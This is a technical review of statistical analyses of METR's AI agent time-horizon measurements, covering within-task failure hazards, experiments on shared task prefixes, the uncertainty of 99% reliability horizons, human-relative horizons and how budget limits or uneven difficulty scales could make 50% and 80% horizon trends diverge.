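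METR roughly divides GPT-5's tasks into thirds that it always solves, never solves or sometimes solves. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task in the last group, two runs would both succeed on an average of 42% of all tasks. On a curve with β = 0.8, that corresponds to a k of about 1.65. The thirds are too approximate to make this estimate reliable, but the example shows how strong agreement between runs implies a k above 1.

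Zhao proved, without assuming the Weibull formula, that if the average hazard up to each point never increases, the multiplier is at least 2 at every task length. A multiplier reliably below 2 therefore counts against both constant and falling hazards, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises at every moment.

### What METR's runs suggest

Zhao applied this method to METR's public records, which contain about 41,600 runs on the original suite and 24,000 on the current one. None of his main analyses gave a 95% interval for k entirely below 1. METR's repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, although they don't rule it out for every model.

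For the leading agents (those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes), most results suggest a rising hazard. On the current suite, estimates of k range from 1.3 for Claude Opus 4 to 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the interval is entirely above 1 for nine of the ten agents. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4.

Zhao also cites a preprint in which Merlet Echavarría measured how much an agent's 50% horizon shrinks when the agent must succeed in four runs out of four. With a constant hazard, the horizon would be four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría found it was only about 2.3 times shorter on the original suite and 2.4 times on the current one, which in Zhao's model implies a k of about 1.6. The anonymous ICLR submission also found values of k above 1 after correcting for task difficulty. All three analyses use METR's runs, so they do not independently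 confirm one another.

The next table shows how Zhao's result depends on the choice of data. Each entry gives the number of leading agents whose interval for k lies entirely above 1, out of those for which he could calculate an interval.

| Data used | Original suite | Current suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
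| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | none available | 0 of 6 |

The source of the human times makes the biggest difference. With only the timed tasks, Zhao could not exclude a constant or falling hazard for any leading agent on the current suite. The loss of data is probably part of the reason, because estimated times are more common among long tasks, and leaving them out removes many of the tasks that strong agents fail. But the estimates of k also moved towards 1. Across all the agents Zhao could analyse on the current suite, the median k was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with only timed tasks and 1.0 with only tasks whose times were estimated.

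Oddly, both groups of tasks give a lower k than the two combined. This can happen if the share of estimated times changes with task length, because the method compares results at one length with results at another. Errors in the estimates may also be a cause. Random errors in human times generally push k down, which would fit the low value for estimated tasks. When Zhao adjusted for such errors using SIMEX, the median k for leading agents on the current suite rose from 1.9 to 2.3, but the adjustment may overcorrect, as it may for Barry's horizons. Zhao could not determine which explanation was right.

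Runs that start together might fail together, for instance because of the same server fault. This would look like agreement caused by the task's difficulty and would push k up. Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, where each run in a batch starts within an hour of the one before. The result held for all five leading agents on the original suite. On the current suite, only five agents had enough such pairs, and the result held for three.

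Zhao's estimates also assume a logistic success curve, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Excluding tasks shorter than eight minutes barely changed Zhao's counts, which were then four of five agents on the original suite and nine of ten on the current one. However, the remaining data still included tasks of 8 to 30 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat. When Zhao allowed the curve to take any decreasing shape, the intervals became too wide to be informative.

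### Are long tasks harder from the start?

Even a precise estimate of k would not show whether failure becomes more or less likely during a task, because the estimate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. Applying it to a single task requires the prefix assumption, which is that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the results would show the same pattern as if the hazard rose during each task.

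Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task but proportional to the task's length. It is 10% per hour on a one-hour task, 20% per hour on a two-hour task and 40% per hour on a four-hour task. The total hazard is then 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6, which grows with the square of task length, as it would if k were 2. Repeated runs would therefore give an estimate of k = 2, even though the agent's risk does not rise during any task.

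The anonymous ICLR submission contains a general version of this result. If hazards throughout a task increase with its total length raised to some power, the k estimated from the data is the true k plus that power. For example, if the hazard falls within each task, with k = 0.6, but is also proportional to the task's length, the estimate would be 1.6. Such a link between hazard and length is plausible, since an agent on a larger project may have to read more code before it can do anything useful.

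More runs on the same tasks would not solve the problem. METR's data record whether an attempt passed at the end. Zhao proved that such pass rates can contradict the prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when an agent does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. If success falls with length, a single survival curve will always fit the pass rates, as though every short task were the opening of a longer one. This holds even if the early part of long tasks is much harder than the short tasks.

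### An experiment with shared first steps

Zhao tested the assumption by giving language models the same steps as a complete task and as the first half of a longer one. The model receives a starting number x_0 and two lists of coefficients, a and b. At each step it calculates x_k = a_k x_(k−1) + b_k, so every answer depends on the one before. All the values are single digits, and a program can check each step. The 24-step version of a problem is identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

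In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, attempted each of 100 problems eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got them right in 87% of runs of the shorter version (697 of 800), but in only 72% of runs of the longer one (573 of 800). It did worse in the longer version on 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18. In three further comparisons on new problems, the drops were 14, 13 and 9.5 percentage points.

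The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Zhao tested this model on 48-step and 96-step versions of the task because it made almost no errors on shorter ones. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Zhao counted long runs that gave no readable answer as failures, but even if all of them had got the first 48 steps right, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

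Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B seems to come from longer lists of coefficients. In one experiment, longer lists accounted for 11.5 points of the drop and the request for more steps for 1.3, while an extra sentence in some of the prompts offset 3.3 points, leaving a total of 9.5. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less text than usually causes trouble for language models. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and the request for more steps also had a clear effect. Of these changes, the longer lists most resemble a real project, because an agent on a large software task also starts with more material.

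In a second experiment with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48, counting only runs that were correct through step 18. The failure rate on the first six steps did not differ measurably between the two task lengths. The hazard at a given step therefore depends on how much of the task remains, which a model with one hazard curve for all task lengths cannot represent.

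The experiments also give direct evidence that the hazard rises within a run. If a problem's average hazard never increased, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B was below that minimum by about 50 percentage points or more in every experiment. In the equivalent test over 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b was 13 points below the minimum. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption, because both probabilities come from the same runs.

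The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value of x_24, its failure rate returned to the level of the 24-step task. That could be because the lists were shorter again or because the model's earlier reasoning was no longer in its context. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

This task therefore has both a rising hazard and a length effect, and comparing tasks of different lengths combines the two. In one comparison, this method estimated k at 7.5, while the same estimator applied within the 48-step runs gave 4.2. The method correctly showed that the hazard rises but exaggerated the rise. If METR's tasks behaved the same way, the true k would be lower than Zhao's estimates of 1.3 to 2.8 and could be below 1.

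### Do these results apply to agents?

Zhao's experiments tested two small open models on one kind of arithmetic puzzle, without tools or feedback from an environment. The number of steps cannot be converted into human time, so the size of the effect cannot be applied to METR's curves. Whether long agent tasks begin with harder work than short ones is still unknown.

The length effect extends beyond small models and chained arithmetic. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models make substantially more errors when one prompt combines several tasks, even if they solve each task reliably on its own. Accumulated independent errors can't fully explain the increase, which also occurs in Claude Opus 5. The paper attributes the increase to an implicit thinking budget, because models spend fewer tokens on each task when there are several. Such a budget can't fully explain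 Zhao's puzzle, because Qwen3-8B generated more tokens per step when the chain doubled in length.

There is also evidence that error rates rise over longer exchanges. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn but became less accurate as the exchange went on. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did on turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering.

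If the first error counts as failure, this effect can't raise the hazard, because an attempt that has not yet failed has no mistakes in its history. But accuracy on turn 100 was below its initial level even after an error-free history, so the length of the exchange also lowered accuracy. On real agent tasks, an early mistake can often be repaired. An agent can also continue with a flawed piece of code for a long time and fail only when something else depends on it.

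*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents' runs, models this process using the rates at which an agent makes errors, repairs them, and fails because of those that remain. Even if these rates are constant, the hazard rises at first because the agent starts with no errors. It levels off once errors accumulate no faster than the agent repairs them or fails. The review cites a study of 1,794 coding runs in which errors tended to occur early but show their effects late. Another study, of 2,518 runs, found that agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors.

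Several results in the review are consistent with a hazard that rises after an error, but most are observational. Agents make more errors on harder tasks, so difficulty may account for part of the link between early errors and later failure. The pooling problem therefore also affects step-by-step records. In one dataset on predicting failure, the predictions' accuracy seemed to come mainly from comparisons between runs on different tasks. Early in a run, the predictions could hardly distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task.

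To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check agents partway through a task as well as at the end. Zhao suggests building tasks of different lengths that share their opening steps, and recording whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance. Running the same task at two lengths gives the most precise comparison, but it isn't essential. When he randomly assigned half of his problems to each length, the test still detected the length effect in all 200 random splits for one experiment and in 76% for another. Checkpoints will be harder to define for open-ended software projects, where two good solutions may have little in common halfway through.

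## Does the pattern extend to 99% reliability?

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but nobody has the data to check this. Parallel trends at 50% and 80% reveal little about an agent's rare failures on short tasks, which determine the 99% horizon. The length of the 99% horizon is also very uncertain, because success curves that agree exactly at 50% and 80% can put it anywhere from 1/185 to 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon.

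### METR's extrapolation

On its page of current measurements, METR bases this prediction on the similarity of the trends at 50% and 80%.

Under the accelerated failure time (AFT) model, all horizons grow by the same factor, so the 99% horizon would grow as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. But the model would have to hold at success rates near 100%, and the 50% and 80% trends test it only at lower rates. At its 80% horizon, an agent fails one attempt in five, so its most common kinds of failure determine that horizon. At its 99% horizon, it fails one attempt in a hundred, and a single rare kind of failure could account for all of those failures.

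Suppose that 3% of tasks contain a trap, such as a misleading instruction, that new agents handle no better than old ones. The hazard stays constant during any task. The mean time to failure is 10 minutes on tasks with a trap, and on the other 97% it grows tenfold with each generation of agents.

| Mean failure time on ordinary tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 66 minutes | 20 minutes | 48 seconds |
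| 1,000 minutes | 11 hours (×10) | 3.2 hours (×9.7) | 2.8 minutes (×3.5) |
| 10,000 minutes | 110 hours (×10) | 32 hours (×10) | 3.9 minutes (×1.4) |

(Growth factors are relative to the row above.)

The 50% and 80% horizons look almost perfectly parallel, but the 99% horizon can't get much past four minutes while the trap remains. If developers removed the trap at the last stage, the 99% horizon would grow faster than the others, rising from 3.9 minutes to 100 minutes, while the 50% horizon would grow by only 5%.

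The 99% horizon also falls at much shorter task lengths than the 50% horizon, and the two may not behave alike. In the GPT-4 era, the 50% horizon passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length. The 99% horizon would reach that range years later and grow unusually fast while passing through it.

METR's fitted curves can't independently show whether the pattern extends to 99% reliability. The 99% horizon on a log-logistic curve is T50 × 99^(−1/β), so it depends on the same two numbers as the 80% horizon. With the slopes Zhao published for ten leading agents, this formula gives 99% horizons between 20 seconds and 2.3 minutes, which don't tend to rise with the 50% horizon. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 6.6-fold while the calculated 99% horizon fell from 30 seconds to 20.

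These figures contradict METR's prediction if taken literally, but the slopes are uncertain, and the formula magnifies any error in them. On a logarithmic axis, the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as far below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. Halving T80/T50 therefore divides T99/T50 by about ten, whether the halving comes from a real change in slope or from measurement error.

### How far below the 50% horizon is it?

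The level of the 99% horizon is a separate question from its growth rate. The table compares a constant hazard with three curves that have the same 50% and 80% horizons as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the value Ord took as typical of AI agents.

| Success curve | T50/T80 | T50/T99 | T50/T99.9 | 99% horizon if T50 is two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 | 69 | 690 | 104 seconds |
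| Lognormal, σ = 2.24 | 6.6 | 185 | 1,030 | 39 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 6.6 | 520 | 12,200 | 14 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 1,160 | 54,200 | 6 seconds |

The log-logistic curve's 99% horizon is about 2.2 times as long as the Weibull curve's. Published comparisons give much larger gaps. Ord reports a twentyfold gap at 99%. Hamilton reports a tenfold gap at one success rate and a hundredfold gap at another, but he labels both rates 99.9%, so at least one label is wrong.

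The choice of curve alone can't produce gaps this large if the curves agree at 50% and 80%. With κ = 0.6, their time horizons would differ by a factor of 2.2 at 99% reliability, 4.4 at 99.9% and 8.9 at 99.99%. Even with the much lower κ that Hamilton found for people, the factor would be only 3.6 at 99%.

Part of the explanation may be that Hamilton fitted the two curves separately, so they need not agree exactly in the middle, and a modest disagreement there becomes a large one at 99%. If the curves had the same 50% horizon but the log-logistic's 80% horizon were 1.9 times as long as the Weibull's, the gap at 99% would be about 20-fold. But Hamilton describes the two sets of horizons as basically equal between 20% and 80% success, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly twofold difference at 80%.

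Fitting the two curves separately doesn't always produce a large gap between their 99% horizons. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry fitted both curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, and his figures imply 99% horizons that differ only 2.4-fold. So the 20-fold figure reflects either fits that disagree more in the middle than Hamilton's description suggests, or an error. Ord gives no working that would show which, but either way the figure isn't a reliable measure of the effect of choosing one curve over the other.

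Ord's broader conclusion, that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, doesn't depend on that figure. Barry's fits for Opus 4.6 show how much the 99% horizon can vary for a single agent.

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 68 min | 8 seconds |
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h | 70 min | 19 seconds |
| Log-logistic, one slope for all agents | 8 h 20 min | 96 min | 2 minutes |

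The longest 80% horizon in the table is 1.4 times the shortest, but the longest 99% horizon is about 16 times the shortest. The shared slope gives the longest 99% horizon, two minutes, and it also predicted held-out results best. Its success on those results is weak evidence for two minutes over 19 seconds, because Barry's scores covered tasks of all lengths and hardly tested the curve near 99%, where a reliability ceiling could also matter.

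### How long would the 99% horizon take to catch up?

If the horizons grow in parallel, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a fixed delay, as the 80% horizon does. With a doubling time of D, the delay is D × log₂(T50/T99).

Ord calculated in 2025 that AI agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. He assumed a constant hazard rate and time horizons that double every seven months, which give a delay of 6.1 doublings, or 3.6 years before rounding. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would add about two years.

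Horizons have grown faster since then. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time for the 50% horizon as about 188 days over the whole period but 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The next table shows the delay at the old and new rates.

| Success curve | Doublings between T99 and T50 | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 4.3 months per doubling |
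|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.24 | 7.5 | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 9.0 | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 10.2 | 5.9 years | 3.6 years |

Horizons now double faster than when Ord made his calculation, which shortens the delay. But a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 puts the 99% horizon further below the 50% horizon, which lengthens it. These changes nearly cancel out, giving the same 3.6 years as his original assumptions.

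On the Weibull curve, however, adding another nine of reliability takes 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3. That would take about two years even at the faster rate, and more than three at the old rate.

These delays are much less sensitive to the choice of curve than the 99% horizon itself, because a tenfold error in that horizon shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the current rate. For example, an agent would reach a 99% horizon as long as Opus 4.6's 50% horizon 2.8 years after Opus 4.6 if all agents share one slope, 4.0 years after it with Opus 4.6's own log-logistic slope, and 4.4 years after it with a Weibull curve. All three estimates assume that horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months. They also assume that the 99% horizon grows at the same rate, which the data don't show.

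### What would it take to measure?

In its January 2026 note, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. METR doesn't derive this number in the note, but it matches the statistical rule of three. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 passes would put it below 1%.

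Even 300 tasks would give only a rough estimate of an agent's reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail three of them on average, and one with a rate of 98% would fail six. But the 98% agent would fail three or fewer about 15% of the time.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, fewer than it would need for a single range of task lengths. Repeating each task more often would add little, because runs of the same task usually have the same result. The tasks also have to be diverse enough to include the problems that make the agent fail. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long. If 3% of all tasks contained such a problem, a random sample of 14 would include none of them 65% of the time.

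Errors in the tasks are another obstacle. In its note, METR asks for label noise far below 1%, meaning that far fewer than 1% of tasks are broken, unfair or wrongly scored. Suppose that 0.5% of tasks are flawed in ways that make every agent fail. An agent then has to succeed on 99.5% of the sound tasks to score 99% overall. On the log-logistic curve with β = 0.73, its measured 99% horizon would be 2.6 times too short. With 0.1% bad tasks, the error would be about 15%, which is tolerable. Flawed tasks get into even carefully built suites, and METR removed some when it updated its own, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*.

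The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. Two of the three estimates for Opus 4.6, 8 and 19 seconds, are as short as METR's single-step tasks. A 99% horizon that short would describe how reliably the agent makes one small decision, which may have little to do with how it fails over a long piece of work.

Measuring still higher success rates requires far more tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing a Weibull curve from a logistic one at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent. The rule of three gives a similar order of magnitude, since showing that the failure rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 passes without a failure.

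The two curves are easier to tell apart on longer tasks. At the length where the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 predicts 1% failures, the matching log-logistic curve predicts 0.56%, and a standard test would need more than 2,000 independent tasks of that length to distinguish them reliably. On tasks 7.4 times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve predicts 10% success and the log-logistic 19%, so about 100 tasks would be enough. Hamilton also recommends collecting data on longer tasks for this reason. But results from long tasks can help predict the 99% horizon only if one formula describes both ends of the curve. A trap in 3% of tasks would barely affect success on long tasks, where most attempts fail anyway, and could still determine the 99% horizon.

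### A threshold that falls as tasks get longer

A fixed success rate is a demanding standard for people too. METR's fitted curve for the people who attempted its tasks crosses 50% success at a task length of 98 minutes. Extrapolating that curve to 99% gives a human time horizon of less than two seconds.

The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. This is the task length at which the agent's fitted success curve crosses the human one. The human success rate, which the agent must match, falls from 50% at 98 minutes to 22% at 16 hours and about 3% at one month. GPT-5's human-relative horizon is 269 minutes, about twice its 50% horizon of 137 minutes in the same fits.

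The post finds that the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Most of this difference follows from the shapes of the two curves. Two log-logistic curves cross at the task length t where the odds of failure are equal:

(t/T_AI)^β_AI = (t/T_human)^β_human,

where T_AI and T_human are the 50% horizons. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

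ln t = (β_AI ln T_AI − β_human ln T_human)/(β_AI − β_human).

If the AI's slope and the human curve stay the same, ln t rises by β_AI/(β_AI − β_human) for each unit that ln T_AI rises, so the human-relative horizon grows that many times as fast as the 50% horizon. The post gives slopes of 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.39 for people. These are per doubling of task length, but the unit cancels in the ratio. The factor is therefore 0.58/(0.58 − 0.39), or about 3. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the human-relative horizon doubles every 2.2 months.

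The faster trend measures the same improvement against a standard that gets easier as tasks get longer, so it doesn't show that agents are improving faster than METR thought. If people succeeded equally often at every length, β_human would be zero, the factor would be 1, and the human-relative horizon would be an ordinary fixed-threshold horizon.

The result depends heavily on how well people do on the longest tasks. The post models two hypothetical groups of stronger participants, whose success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. The growth factors in the table follow from the post's assumptions and GPT-5's slope, and the dates are the post's forecasts.

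| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Growth factor | Implied doubling time | Forecast date when agents overtake people at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's participants) | 3.1 | 2.2 months | September 2026 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 1.8 | 3.8 months | December 2026 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 1.3 | 5.4 months | April 2027 |

There are good reasons to think METR's human curve is too low for long tasks. METR itself has downplayed the human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that participants had an eight-hour limit. Both problems would lower human success most on long tasks, making the human curve too steep and the growth factor too high. The post also has to extrapolate the human curve far beyond the tasks anyone attempted, all of which took less than a day.

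The forecasts in the last column conflict with parallel trends. If agents' slopes stay constant and steeper than the human slope, the human-relative horizon grows exponentially but remains finite, so people always keep an advantage on long enough tasks. Agents can overtake people at every length only if their curves flatten to match the human slope. The post predicts that this will happen, and finds that a trend that reaches infinity on a finite date fits the human-relative horizon much better than an exponential. It notes that this result depends on which models are included, and the trend in the slopes is noisy.

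Such flattening affected Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope was 0.40, almost the same as the human slope, in fits made before METR corrected a regularisation error that had made the curves too flat. As a result, an addendum to the post lists its human-relative horizon as 444 billion minutes, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though the author cautions against taking the number seriously. When the comparison uses the hypothetical participants who succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4.

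The flat slope that produced the figure of 444 billion minutes also gave Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon that is short relative to its 50% horizon, and would make its 99% horizon shorter still. The human-relative horizon can therefore rise sharply while an agent becomes less reliable on short tasks. According to the post, fixed thresholds are still useful when work must meet an absolute standard of reliability, which is usually why people want to know a 99% horizon.

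## What would a real break in the pattern look like?

In a real break, the shape of agents' success curves would keep changing, so the 50% and 80% horizons would grow at different rates on the same tasks. The two horizons can also separate temporarily without any change in how agents fail. For example, a fixed limit on an agent's budget stops the 50% horizon from growing before it stops the 80% horizon. If difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths, the two horizons also jump at different dates.

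### How fast the gap changes

In the standard families of success curves, horizons have the form ln T_p = μ + σz_p, where μ is the agent's position on the logarithmic time axis, σ is the spread of its failure times, and z_p depends only on the success rate p. Suppose that from one generation of agents to the next, μ changes by μ′ per year and σ by σ′ per year. The logarithm of each horizon then grows by μ′ + σ′z_p per year. Subtracting the rate at 80% from the rate at 50% gives

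growth of ln T50 − growth of ln T80 = σ′(z_50 − z_80).

The overall pace of improvement, μ′, cancels out of the difference between the two growth rates, so the horizons grow at different rates only while σ is changing. On METR's log-logistic curves, σ is 1/β and z_50 − z_80 is ln 4, so the difference is ln 4 times the yearly change in 1/β. If growth is counted in doublings, the difference is twice the yearly change in 1/β.

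For example, a 50% horizon that doubles every 4.3 months doubles 2.8 times a year. If 1/β rises by 0.1 a year, the 80% horizon doubles only 2.6 times a year, or once every 4.6 months. After three years, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a third smaller. METR's original doubling times, 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, imply that 1/β rose by 0.004 a year. Its revised figures of 207 and 204 days imply that 1/β fell by 0.013 a year.

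The formula also shows how much a flatter curve can slow growth in the 80% horizon. In Zhao's fits, the 50% horizon grew by 1.18 doublings between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the curve flattened, with 1/β rising by 0.40. The flattening reduced the 80% horizon's growth by 0.80 doublings, to 0.38 doublings, or 30%. If 1/β had risen by more than 0.59, the 80% horizon would have shrunk.

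A widening gap means agents' success falls more gradually with the logarithm of task length. Agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on shorter ones. This would happen if progress were uneven or if new agents inherited some of their predecessors' faults. A narrowing gap means success drops more sharply around one task length, with an agent almost always succeeding at shorter tasks and almost never at longer ones.

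The gap between the horizons can widen indefinitely, but it can narrow only until they are equal, because the 80% horizon can't exceed the 50% horizon. With β = 1, the gap is two doublings, so the 80% horizon can outgrow the 50% horizon by at most a factor of four. The gap could also change in a single step, after which the horizons would grow in parallel again at a new ratio. The low ratios of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 could be a step, the start of a drift or a measurement error, and three agents released within a few months aren't enough to tell which.

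### A fixed limit

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard but always fails tasks that take humans more than eight hours, because it runs out of budget. Suppose also that new agents have lower hazards but the same limit.

| Half-life without the limit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.32 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 2.6 hours | 0.32 |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 5.2 hours | 0.64 |
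| 25 hours or more | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 |

With a half-life of 16 hours, the agent still succeeds on 71% of eight-hour tasks but on no longer ones, so its 50% horizon is exactly eight hours. If the half-life doubled every 4.3 months, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours about seven months after the 50% horizon stalled there. Horizons at lower success rates stall earlier. The 20% horizon reaches eight hours when the half-life is 3.4 hours, so it would give the earliest warning of a limit.

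AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that tasks that take people longer also require more computation from agents, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones, which means a fixed budget can hide more of an agent's ability as models improve.

When measuring time horizons, AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Without the cap, its agents succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap, together with the simple software around the models, understates what the agents can do. In its experiments on simulated computer networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A cap makes horizons measurable and comparable, but it could also stop the 50%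 and 80% horizons from growing in parallel.

A token limit would be less abrupt than the limit in the table, because tasks that take humans the same time need different numbers of tokens. Suppose the budget runs out at a median of 8 hours of human time, and within a factor of two of that on about two-thirds of tasks. If these lengths are lognormally distributed, an agent that fails for no other reason has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 4.5 hours, so the ratio rises to 0.56 instead of 1.

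The trends would stay parallel if testers raised the budget enough to double the limit each time the half-life doubled. To check for a fixed limit, they can count the runs that ended because the budget ran out, then repeat those tasks with a larger budget. If the 50% horizon starts growing again, the budget caused the stall. METR's original study set no time limit for agents and gave them a generous token budget, so a budget limit is unlikely to have shaped its early trends.

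### A change in the yardstick

Horizons use human time as a yardstick for difficulty, and the yardstick may not be even. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with a model in which the log odds of success are

α_j − βf(log₂ t),

where α_j is agent j's ability, f converts human time to difficulty, and β is the same for every agent. METR's curves make f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer, and fitted one bent curve, called a spline, for all 26 agents. This is the curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

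The bent curve predicted results on held-out task families better than a straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from agents with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of them the new 50% horizon lies outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. The bent curve had the same advantage when Nguyen and Fithian allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR had tried flexible curves earlier without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each agent.

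As a simplified example of how the flat range affects horizons, suppose that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as one doubling of task length does elsewhere. Also suppose that each generation of agents halves the odds of failure on every task, and that β is set so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon wherever each doubling adds the same difficulty.

| Generation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | T80/T50 |
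|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 15 seconds | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 |

The 50% horizon jumps 15-fold in the third generation, and the 80% horizon does the same in the fifth. Between those jumps, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon falls to about 0.03, although every generation improves on the last in exactly the same way. Real jumps would be smoother because the flat range has no sharp edges and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

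METR's own trend lines largely hide such jumps. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, put on the same scale as METR's 50% horizons, agreed with them almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own 50% horizons matched METR's less closely. A straight-line fit uses an agent's results on tasks of every length, so it can estimate ability well but still give the wrong task length, in human time, for a 50% success rate. METR's 50% and 80% lines can therefore stay parallel while the true horizons move apart.

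The flat range can't easily explain the recent low ratios. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 all have 80% horizons of more than an hour in Zhao's fits, so both their 50% and 80% horizons are beyond it. The ratio should recover as the 80% horizon leaves the flat range, but the measured ratio fell. The straight and bent curves are also nearly the same for the strongest agents.

Longer tasks could add new bends to the relationship between task length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours, and they warn that checks based on a straight-line model would not detect a bend. This matters for the much longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, especially if many of them require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.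 If difficulty rose steeply among the longest tasks, the 50% horizon would slow before the 80% horizon, much as it does under a fixed budget, but a larger budget would not remove the effect.

### Constant ratio or constant delay?

The accelerated failure time (AFT) model and a bent difficulty scale make different predictions about how the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon. Under the AFT model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. If ρ is that fraction and d is an agent's release date,

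T80(d) = ρ × T50(d).

On a bent scale, the 50% horizon is the task length at which βf equals the agent's ability α. At 80% success, the log odds are ln 4, so the 80% horizon is the length at which βf equals α − ln 4. An agent's 80% horizon is therefore the same as the 50% horizon of an agent whose ability is lower by ln 4. If ability rises by r per year, developers released that weaker agent (ln 4)/r years earlier:

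T80(d) = T50(d − (ln 4)/r).

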